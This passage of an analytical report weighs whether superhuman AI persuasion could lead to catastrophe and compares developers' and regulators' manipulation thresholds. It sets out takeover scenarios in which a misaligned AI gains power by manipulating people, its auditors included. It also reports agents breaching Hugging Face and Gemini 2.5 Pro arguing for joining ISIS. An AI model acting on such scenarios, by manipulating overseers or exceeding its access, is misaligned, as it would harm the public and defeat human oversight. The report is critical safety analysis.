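The list of experts also has large gaps, with no salespeople, negotiators, trial lawyers or preachers, and no confidence tricksters, who would be the obvious comparison for fraud. Selling and negotiating differ from debating because the other side has something to lose and can walk away. The researchers paid volunteers about £12 an hour to stay and read. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to get somebody's attention and keep it for a quarter of an hour, and long blocks of text may do neither well.

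## How could superhuman language skill lead to catastrophe?

In the experiments with expert debaters, AI moved strangers' opinions on subjects such as the state pension age a few points further than people did. Causing a catastrophe would take much more than that. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of harm on the scale of a world war or a very deadly pandemic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a disaster humanity could never recover from, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the argument in the philosopher's 2014 book, uses a narrower definition, equating existential catastrophe with the extinction of human civilisation.

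The wider definition of catastrophe matters here because words harm people only through what someone then does or fails to do. It is easier to imagine an AI model persuading a country to accept a dictator than causing human extinction through persuasion.

Researchers worry that superhuman language skill could lead to catastrophe in three ways. An AI system with its own goals could gain power by influencing people. A small group could use persuasive AI to take or keep power. Society could also gradually lose its ability to reason and correct its mistakes, without anyone intending it.

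### AI that gains power through people

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one of Bostrom's chapters, lists six "superpowers" that might help an AI system take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the system could use to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants. The others are improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, hacking, inventing technology and making money. With social manipulation as the means, the argument runs:

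1. Developers build a system whose goals conflict with people's.
2. The system can plan months or years ahead, and it seeks power because power would help it reach its goals.
3. It influences people well enough to get that power.
4. People can't take the power back.

Bostrom argues that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources. These are general claims about intelligent systems, and being better at writing or debating doesn't by itself make a model more likely to have dangerous goals. Language skill affects whether the system could gain power by influencing people, and on present evidence that part of the argument is weak.

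Bostrom calls a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This is a much stricter standard than outscoring every person in a reference class. A system could beat each of the world's debaters one at a time and still be less persuasive than all the journalists, politicians, teachers and relatives combined who are telling people something else. No experiment has come close to showing social manipulation that meets Bostrom's standard.

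Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since an elephant has a much bigger brain but can't make mice do anything.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that much less skill would be enough. It cites Lenin, Napoleon and Hitler, who took over countries with only human abilities, in reply to the objection that society, unlike software, notices strange events, adapts and pushes back. According to the post, an AI system could do the same by helping ambitious people into power. It could back many of them, put more effort into those who made progress, and wait years for a crisis.

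This is a fair reply to Bostrom's high bar, but history also contains a great many would-be dictators who failed. The post admits as much and relies on a large number of attempts. Whether numbers help depends on whether the failures stay secret. Suppose the system makes one attempt after another, and each has a probability $p$ of success and a probability $d$ of exposing the whole scheme, which ends it. The chance of succeeding before exposure is

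$$\frac{p}{p+d}$$

In a hypothetical case where one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and one in 100 exposes the scheme, the system has at most about a 9% chance of succeeding before it is exposed, however many times it tries. The chance would reach 50% only if exposure were as rare as success.

The people the model helped would also have their own plans, and attempts to influence people don't always have the intended effect. Burtell and Woodside point out in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but the public responded by demanding safer food.

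*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites "AI psychosis" as evidence that people are easy to manipulate. In these cases, people become deluded during long conversations with a chatbot and sometimes wreck their lives. The author accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect others too. Such cases show that a chatbot can seriously harm a vulnerable person, but not that it can steer that person towards a chosen goal, which a takeover would require.

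One reader of the post asked what a system would do with its power if it was superb at persuasion but couldn't run an economy without people. Another answered that it would convince everybody that AI was safe, get them to build robots faster, and take over once the robots could replace people. If so, persuasion would only give the system time, and it would have to keep people convinced until it no longer needed them.

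Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned system could also influence the judgement of the people who audit it.

### A few people with persuasive AI

A model doesn't need goals of its own to be dangerous if its owners have them. This version of the argument has different premises:

1. A government, party or company controls AI that is much more persuasive than anything its opponents have.
2. It can reach a large share of the public again and again.
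3. People come to support, or at least tolerate, a seizure of power or a level of repression that they would otherwise have resisted.
4. The new rulers can prevent a reversal.

Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) names four AI tools that could help a government do this: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. Amodei fears AI would remove those limits. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He runs one himself, Anthropic, and says such a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

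Amodei expects that much more powerful models will be able to talk many or most people into any ideology after months or years of interaction. His evidence is that today's models already have a strong psychological hold on some users, as "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" show. But becoming attached to a chatbot is different from adopting a political belief chosen by the chatbot's owner, and nobody has tested whether attachment leads people to adopt such beliefs.

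The premise that persuasion would make people tolerate what they would otherwise resist is doubtful, because resistance is behaviour and most persuasion experiments measure opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, in two experiments with 14,779 people. AI got people to sign real petitions and donate money, but its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. The strategy that had worked best on attitudes did worse than all eight strategies aimed at behaviour.

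That makes it hard to use a shift of a few points on an opinion scale to predict how many people would join a protest or stay at home. Burtell and Woodside expect changes in attitude to be the most dangerous, because attitudes are closer to action than opinions. They follow an older usage in which an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid something, and an opinion is what a person usually says when asked. By those definitions, most of these experiments have measured opinions.

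Propaganda may also matter less than the other tools on Amodei's list, because a government with drones that can follow every citizen doesn't need public support. Persuasion would matter more during the rise to power, when soldiers and voters can still refuse, or afterwards as an easy way to keep the population quiet.

### Reach, rivals and stubborn minds

Some researchers think the whole worry is exaggerated. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that fears about how AI will affect persuasion and what people see are "likely to outstrip reality". It predicts that most people will keep following little political news, that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce on a large scale, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits.

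The main reason to agree is that a persuader needs an audience. The average change in a population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each of them. If a chatbot moves the people who talk to it for 15 minutes by 10 points, but only 1% of voters do so, it moves the average voter by 0.1 points. A television advertisement that moves people by 1 point and reaches 60% of voters moves the average voter by 0.6 points, which is six times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about real campaigns, noting that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. Finding the chatbot more listeners would help much more than making it twice as persuasive.

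However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that had attracted 660 million users by 2020. According to its makers, conversations with it averaged 23 turns, compared with nine when people text each other. Getting people's attention is therefore a serious problem for a campaign that contacts strangers, but much less so for the owner of a chatbot that people like. An owner who made a popular companion chatbot preach to its users might lose them, unless the government had banned the alternatives.

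Platforms can also refuse access by making users prove who they are or by removing automated accounts. This would hinder a rogue system or a foreign propagandist. Burtell and Woodside warn that people can copy a stolen model without limit, but they would still need a way to reach an audience. Access controls don't protect against whoever runs the platform. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for, so influence could shift to the suppliers even if every customer had the same model.

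If two parties have equally good AI and equal reach, their efforts to persuade might cancel out, and cheap persuasion might even help small charities and activists against richer opponents. Amodei considers a similar objection, that defences will improve along with the tools of attack. He replies that only AI of comparable power could provide those defences, and that the leading country might extend its lead by using its AI to build better AI. He adds that even if several powerful countries kept one another in check, each could still repress its own people. This last point seems right, since rivalry between governments doesn't protect a citizen who hears only one of them. Among free citizens, each party's AI might persuade mainly its own supporters, which would leave the average opinion unchanged while moving the two camps further apart.

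People may also learn to ignore AI. Labels alone don't seem to have that effect, as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found, but the quiz takers who had caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer did become more cautious. People may learn to distrust AI from being deceived rather than from labels, so a propagandist who is careful to stay truthful might never make them wary.

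Finally, there may be a limit to how much words can persuade people. People's beliefs depend on their jobs, friends, religion and experience, and a persuader can't change those in a conversation. Suppose 60 of 100 opponents of a policy would keep their view whatever anyone told them. If a good canvasser wins over 30 of the other 40, a perfect persuader can win over only ten more. Chess has no such limit, which is one reason a program's dominance at chess is a poor guide to what AI could do in politics. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that persuasion has long affected people's reproductive success, so evolution has probably made us much better at it than at mathematics.

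The debater experiments give some idea of the limit on persuasion. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. So even the human experts hadn't reached the limit, at least for British policy proposals and in the minutes after a chat. The limit is probably much lower for religious beliefs and national loyalty, which few people would give up as readily as their view of the pension age.

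Those effects mostly faded within months, so much depends on repetition. Let $f$ be the share of the remaining distance to full agreement that each conversation covers, and $r$ the share of the earlier change that survives until the next one. After many conversations, the person's position just after each of them settles at

$$x = \frac{f}{1-r(1-f)}$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each conversation moves a person 13% of the remaining distance to full agreement, and that 80% of the change survives until the next one. Regular conversations would then hold her 43% of the way to full agreement. If she grew wary and each conversation covered only 2%, they would hold her at 9%, which is less than the first conversation achieved. If she came to trust the chatbot and each conversation covered 20%, they would hold her at 56%. The danger depends much more on whether people grow to trust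 or suspect a chatbot as they use it than on whether AI beats a debater by four points or six.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* seems convincing against the other objections when applied to ordinary politics in countries with a free press. It is less reassuring about governments that already control the media, because AI that merely reinforces existing habits would suit them very well.

### A society that stops correcting its mistakes

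The gradual route doesn't need a villain, human or artificial:

1. People get much of their information and advice from AI models.
2. Training makes the models good at pleasing or convincing people, whether or not what they write is true.
3. People can't tell when the models are wrong, and journalists, scientists and courts don't catch enough of the errors.
4. Society therefore fails to deal with a catastrophic danger, or makes a disastrous mistake that it can't undo.

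The basis for the premise about training is that anyone can report whether an explanation convinced them, but often only an expert can check whether it was correct. Developers can therefore collect data on whether explanations are convincing much more easily than data on whether they are correct. Burtell and Woodside add that a company has a reason to prevent its model from making obviously false claims, because they lose it customers, but has no such reason to prevent falsehoods that users are unlikely to notice.

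Models can also mislead people when nobody meant them to. In 2022, Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that it was sentient, though Google hadn't designed it to persuade him of that.

Some direct evidence suggests that people can't tell when a model is wrong. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. But they had little time to look anything up, so the experiments probably overstate how bad people are at spotting false claims. Bailey (2025), in *AI Trustwashing Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, observes that many readers treat fluent, confident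 writing as a sign of truth, especially when it appears in a search engine or another tool they already trust.

Burtell and Woodside worry that if machines hold most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs will become highly correlated with the machines' output. This could be harmful even if the machines were usually right. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes/no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all instead follow a model that is right 90% of the time, each voter is more likely to be right, but the majority will be wrong 10% of the time instead of about 2%. The actual loss of accuracy would be smaller, because even without AI, voters read the same newspapers and listen to the same politicians, so their mistakes aren't independent.

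The harm AI does also depends on what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, and that a chatbot that supplies many facts might leave people better informed if the facts are accurate and people can absorb them. False stories are also already easy to produce, and most of them attract little attention, so making them easier to produce may not change much.

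Many people worry about AI-generated fake content and manipulation, but their worry isn't evidence that AI has had the effect they fear. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In a large survey of AI researchers, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. AI researchers are experts in building models, which doesn't make them experts in how voters think.

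The step from poor reasoning to catastrophe is the hardest to defend. Societies have believed many false things and survived, often because events eventually proved them wrong. Poor reasoning would lead to an existential catastrophe only if a society were wrong about something that allows no second attempt, such as controlling very powerful AI, and did not correct the error in time. That is possible, but it makes the decline of public reasoning more a factor that worsens other dangers than a danger in its own right. It might still matter a good deal, because it would worsen several of those dangers at once.

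Burtell and Woodside suggest that the unregulated spread of AI more persuasive than 99% of people could seriously degrade public debate. AI is probably already that persuasive in short typed chats. How people use the models will affect whether this harm occurs at least as much as any further gain in skill.

### What language skill lacks

Most of the language skills that researchers test have little to do with catastrophe. Claude Opus 4.8 can analyse an unfamiliar language such as Komnzo better than nearly every linguistics olympiad contestant, but that skill doesn't change anyone's political beliefs. Translation helps a propagandist reach more people, but an adequate translation is enough for that, and surpassing the best professional translators would add very little.

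Skill at text prediction is also weak evidence of danger. GPT-Neo-125M was better than all 60 people tested at guessing the next token, but nobody would consider it a threat. Predicting how a particular person will react to a message would be far more useful, because a system could then draft many messages and send the most effective one. Low perplexity on web pages doesn't show that a model can do this.

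Reading is more worrying than it looks because AI could do it on a huge scale. Amodei describes AI that reads billions of conversations to find people who disagree with the government. Such a system would have to read well enough to recognize dissent and cheaply enough to cover everybody, but it wouldn't have to read better than a secret policeman.

High scores on these tests are somewhat relevant, because a model that does very well at hard linguistic puzzles may also be good at reasoning and planning. But testers can measure those abilities directly. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Bostrom's argument concerns systems that outperform people in "virtually all domains of interest". A system could be superhuman at every language task and still fall far short of that.

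Even persuasion, the most relevant skill, needs other conditions before any of the routes is complete.

| Condition | AI gains power through people | A few people use AI | Society stops correcting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The system's goals conflict with people's | The users or owners supply them | Nobody needs a harmful goal |
| Planning | The system plans for months or years | People can do the planning | None needed |
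| Access | Influential people, or a large audience | Channels that much of the public uses | Daily use as a source of advice |
| Scale | Possibly a few people | Millions of people | Most of society |
| Why it lasts | The system no longer needs people's help | The rulers can prevent a revolt | Nobody finds the error in time |

A route to catastrophe can't be more likely than the least likely condition it requires. If a route requires access to a large audience, and a group has a 5% chance of gaining it, even a perfect persuader can't raise the group's chance of success by that route above 5%.

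The game of Diplomacy shows what planning adds. Seven players make private deals and then decide whether to keep them. Burtell and Woodside describe how Meta's program Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. It succeeded partly by predicting what the other players intended and fitting its messages to that. An earlier program had learned a version of the game without messages by playing against itself. It did very badly alongside programs trained on human play, which suggests that it needed to understand people as well as the game. Cicero's skill was confined to a board game, which, unlike politics, has fixed rules and a clear winner.

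A model must also make the argument rather than refuse. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tests whether models try to persuade people of harmful things, regardless of whether they succeed. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS, it tried, using both sympathetic and coercive arguments. The researchers also warn that people can get around existing safeguards. Refusals therefore offer some protection against casual users, but very little against a government or company that trains its own model.

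## At what level do developers and regulators say the danger becomes severe?

Several AI companies publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. Most of these thresholds concern weapons, hacking, and AI that does AI research. OpenAI also had thresholds for persuasion from December 2023 until it dropped the category in April 2025, and it described the top one as a "superhuman persuasive threat". Google DeepMind and the European Union have since adopted rules on manipulation, but these don't depend on whether a model is better than people.

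### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. The persuasion rating depended on the strongest kind of human persuasion the model could match with almost no effort or expense. Strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of work, such as holding a personal conversation or producing a polished podcast.

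| Level | The model is about as persuasive as | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | Like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
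| Critical | No human equivalent: it could get "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI planned to rate each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed an advisory group to recommend what to do. He could override the group, and the board could overrule him.

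OpenAI intended the levels as warnings of catastrophic risk, which it defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people. It admitted the levels were speculative and would need refining.

The gap between medium and high is very wide. A random person in conversation is a weak persuader, while somebody who changes a whole country needs an audience and an organisation as well as skill. Professional canvassers and champion debaters fall in between, so it's unclear from the definitions how to rate a model that beats them. OpenAI also didn't name any "change agent" or explain how to compare a model with one.

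A model would reach the critical level only if it could persuade nearly everyone to act against their own interests, not just to agree with it. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed the framework but thought its critical thresholds were too high, because a mistake at that level might be impossible to correct. This worry is reasonable for persuasion in particular, because a model that persuasive might also sway the people deciding whether to stop its development.

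OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently written that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which it could release them. In a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) repeated that it would further develop only models rated high or lower.

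### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Two months later, OpenAI replaced the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To count as a tracked category, a risk has to meet five criteria, partly based on Meta's framework:

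- Plausible: there is a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the ability closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale above.
- Net new: people couldn't already cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it has begun.

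OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria", without specifying which ones they failed.

The best argument for excluding them rests on the "measurable" criterion. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves an opinion, but it's much less clear that this measurement tracks the potential for severe harm, since effects on attitudes didn't correlate with effects on behaviour in the petition and donation experiments. The "irremediable" criterion also gives a reason to exclude them, because most changes of opinion fade within months, although a coup that those opinions had helped to bring about might be permanent.

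It is harder to argue that the risk isn't new, because OpenAI's criterion takes account of cost and scale. Propaganda is ancient, but in 2021 nobody could hire an expert persuader for every voter at almost no cost.

OpenAI seems to have been more flexible about self-improvement, which it made a tracked category in the same revision. It is concerned that AI systems that speed up AI research would produce new abilities too fast for it to find and control the dangers, with consequences that are hard to predict. That path to harm is also indirect, and arguably no easier to measure than the one from persuasion.

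OpenAI could also have made persuasion a "research category", a new group for abilities that don't meet all five criteria but might contribute to severe harm. The group includes nuclear weapons and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests. OpenAI promises to work out how abilities in this group might cause harm, develop better tests for them, and share summaries where feasible, but it made no such promise for persuasion.

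In 2023, OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or secrets) as part of its persuasion category. In 2025, it included social engineering in a research category on long-range autonomy, and deception in one on undermining safeguards. The framework therefore still covers a model that tricks an engineer into revealing a password during a cyberattack, but it has no category for a model that persuades millions of voters.

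OpenAI now handles other persuasion risks through rules on how people use its products. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. When OpenAI announced the change, it also cited its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Its main example is provenance, or technical records of where content came from, and it supported provenance bills in Florida and California. Provenance could help people spot a faked video, but it helps less against persuasion, because AI labels don't seem to make messages less persuasive.

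The new framework also relaxed the rule on releases. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The provision on rivals has more conditions than this. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards only if it announces the change publicly, the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

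### What OpenAI has changed since

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reintroduced persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation", one of its four risk categories. It describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which includes influence operations and election interference. The framework explains how the company intends to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice.

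The framework also has a much lower bar for severe harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But that measure suits an explosion or a cyberattack better than an influence campaign, which may not happen in a single incident or have a clear number of victims.

The other three categories (cyberattacks, weapons, and loss of control over a model) each have three tiers of ability, but harmful manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but without a tier for manipulation, outsiders can't tell what would count as unacceptable. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation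 of its approach to the most serious risks.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that framework too. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its upcoming model Astra was approaching the critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the planned changes included closer monitoring, earlier safeguards during development, and more research into how models reason. The new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. None of the reported changes concerned persuasion.

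OpenAI appears not to have finished rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new practices as still in progress. The company's *Safety* news page listed no revised Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. The April 2025 decision on persuasion therefore still seems to apply.

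OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists human agency as one of the spec's five new core values, meaning that models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow the spec. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* found that the spec's most basic prohibitions had not changed.

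A rule against manipulating people governs a model's behaviour, but it doesn't give OpenAI a threshold for deciding when a model has become too good at manipulation.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", and a model reaches the one for harmful manipulation if somebody could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model, Google DeepMind must make the case that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

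This definition improves on OpenAI's old scale by including behaviour as well as belief, and by considering what a model can do over a series of interactions rather than in a single attempt, such as an op-ed. But "substantially" and "severe" leave a lot to the company's judgement, so a test in which a model moves opinions by ten points can't establish by itself that the model has reached the level.

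The frameworks that Anthropic, Meta and xAI published in 2025 had no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic's thresholds were for weapons of mass destruction and AI research, and Meta's were for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. xAI covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also limited how often its models could lie in an honesty test, but a model can be very persuasive without lying.

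### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as using persuasion, deception or personalised messages to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

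Including decision-makers is sensible because a model that manipulates a president or a general could do great damage without reaching a mass audience, and a definition limited to public opinion would not cover this. The Code leaves each company to set its own danger levels, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. The missing tier in OpenAI's governance framework therefore matters, since that document is also the company's public summary of how it follows the Code.

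Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned companies from selling or using AI systems that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if a system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

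The ban doesn't depend on how skilled the model is. A crude chatbot could break the law by tricking a few lonely people out of their savings, while a model that argues better than every politician might not if it uses accurate facts. The harm can also be far less than catastrophic, since significant harm to one person is enough.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews the science for governments and discusses manipulation, but it sets no danger level of its own.

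| Rule | Ability or conduct | People compared with | Harm required | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Persuasive content and conversation | From a random person to a "country-wide change agent" | Catastrophic | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | No release at high, no further development at critical |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Persuasion not tracked | None | Thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee | Usage rules and investigations |
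| OpenAI, 2026 | Influence operations and election interference | None | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | OpenAI, with board oversight | Mainly monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | None | Severe | Google DeepMind | Safeguards and a safety case before release |
| EU Code, 2025 | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large groups or key decision-makers | None | Large-scale | The company, supervised by the AI Office | Assessment and safeguards |
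| AI Act ban, 2025 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques | None | Significant harm to a person or group | National authorities and courts | Prohibition and fines |

The companies write most of these rules for themselves and decide when a model has crossed a threshold. The ban is the main exception, but it has the lowest threshold for harm and mostly concerns everyday abuses.

### A danger level or rules on use?

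Supporters of usage rules can point out that the harm depends mostly on who is persuading whom of what. The same skill could help a health service encourage vaccination or a dictator discourage protest. A limit on the skill would stop both uses, whereas a usage rule can allow the health service's and forbid the dictator's.

An influence campaign also gives a company more time to react than a biological weapon would. The campaign has to reach many people, usually over weeks or months, and in that time investigators may notice groups of accounts asking for similar messages and shut those accounts down. Closing an account would not contain a pathogen that its user had already made.

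However, usage rules work only where the company can monitor conversations, which it can't do if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download. The 2023 framework addressed theft by requiring security to match a model's level of risk, so a high rating for persuasion would have meant stronger protection for the model.

Usage rules are also a poor defence against the company that wrote them. A developer could change or ignore its rules if it wanted to influence its own users, or if a government pressured it to do so. Danger levels set by the same company can't prevent this either, though published test results would at least let outsiders know how persuasive its models had become. Outside auditors or a regulator would be a better check.

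Investigators who look for propaganda operations may also miss slow influence on ordinary users, because each conversation looks like a normal request for advice. Finding it would require surveying users repeatedly about what they believe and comparing their answers with those of similar people who don't use the chatbot.

The best reason to keep a persuasion category is that it obliges OpenAI to measure the risk. OpenAI promises to publish information about its tests for each tracked category, so dropping persuasion removed the commitment to report on it. A research category would have been a sensible compromise, because OpenAI could have kept its usage rules and continued studying the risk without holding back a model over a danger it didn't yet know how to measure.

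### "Better than humans" as a danger level

None of these rules on persuasion or manipulation makes "better than humans" the test for severe danger. OpenAI's 2023 critical level comes closest, but it uses "superhuman" only to explain why the level matters. The definition itself requires that a model be able to persuade almost anyone to act against their interests. No human can do that, so a model that met the definition would certainly be superhuman. But a model could be more persuasive than every living person and still fall far short of the definition, because even the best human persuaders fail with many people.

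OpenAI does compare models with people for other abilities. In its 2025 framework, one sign of critical self-improvement is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". In its 2026 governance framework, the top tier for loss of control describes a model "superior to the most expert humans" at most complex projects. A comparison with experts is more informative for these abilities than for writing, because doing research or running a complex project is much closer to independent power. Even so, the description of that tier also includes the ability to work alone for long periods and escape detection.

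On 30 November 2026, OpenAI made a more general proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-intentioned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of thresholds. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

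OpenAI proposes basing the thresholds on perplexity, a language score it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests. It published its models' progress on this measure but proposed no number for any threshold.

Perplexity would be awkward to use across companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki himself accepts that scores are hard to compare between labs.

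One reason is that perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 600 bits. If the first model's developer divides the passage into 200 tokens, its average loss is 3 bits and its perplexity is $2^3 = 8$. If the other developer divides it into 300 tokens, the average loss is 2 bits and the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. The second model looks much better without predicting anything more accurately. Testers can correct for this by calculating the loss per character. For $N$ tokens and $C$ characters,

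$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{N\log_2(\text{perplexity})}{C}$$

Both models then score 0.6. But the companies would still have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of their training data. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Perplexity also misses some of the most important improvements. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning like o1's. It could also miss gains in persuasion. In the *Levers* experiments, extra training in persuasion increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model did, so a company could make a model considerably more persuasive without moving it closer to a limit on perplexity.

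Perplexity also cannot show how far a model has surpassed people, because nobody has a reliable human figure to compare it with. If the danger level had been set at predicting text better than humans, small, harmless models would have reached it in 2019. OpenAI could still use perplexity to decide when a new model differs enough from the last one to need a new review.

OpenAI proposes criteria for passing the first threshold that focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing, because this has become harder as models have become more capable. This is more practical than comparing models with people, because a developer can plant known misbehaviour in a test and count how often its monitors catch it, without having to identify the best human writer or persuader.

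## What evidence would show that a dangerous level has been reached?

Developers can't test whether a model is dangerous by letting it try to swing a real election, so they have to use a harmless substitute and judge how much they can learn from the result about the real risk. OpenAI compared its models with people arguing on an internet forum, and had models try to trick one another. Google DeepMind ran experiments with paid participants. Both companies concluded that the models were below the danger levels they had set, but the tests measured much smaller effects than those levels describe.

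### OpenAI's forum test

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a persuasion test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive replies that people had written to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Evaluators read a post with one reply, by a person or a model, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

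A model's percentile was the probability that a random reply by the model got a higher rating than a random human reply. GPT-4o and o1 both scored at about the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI defined "clear superhuman performance" as above the 95th percentile.

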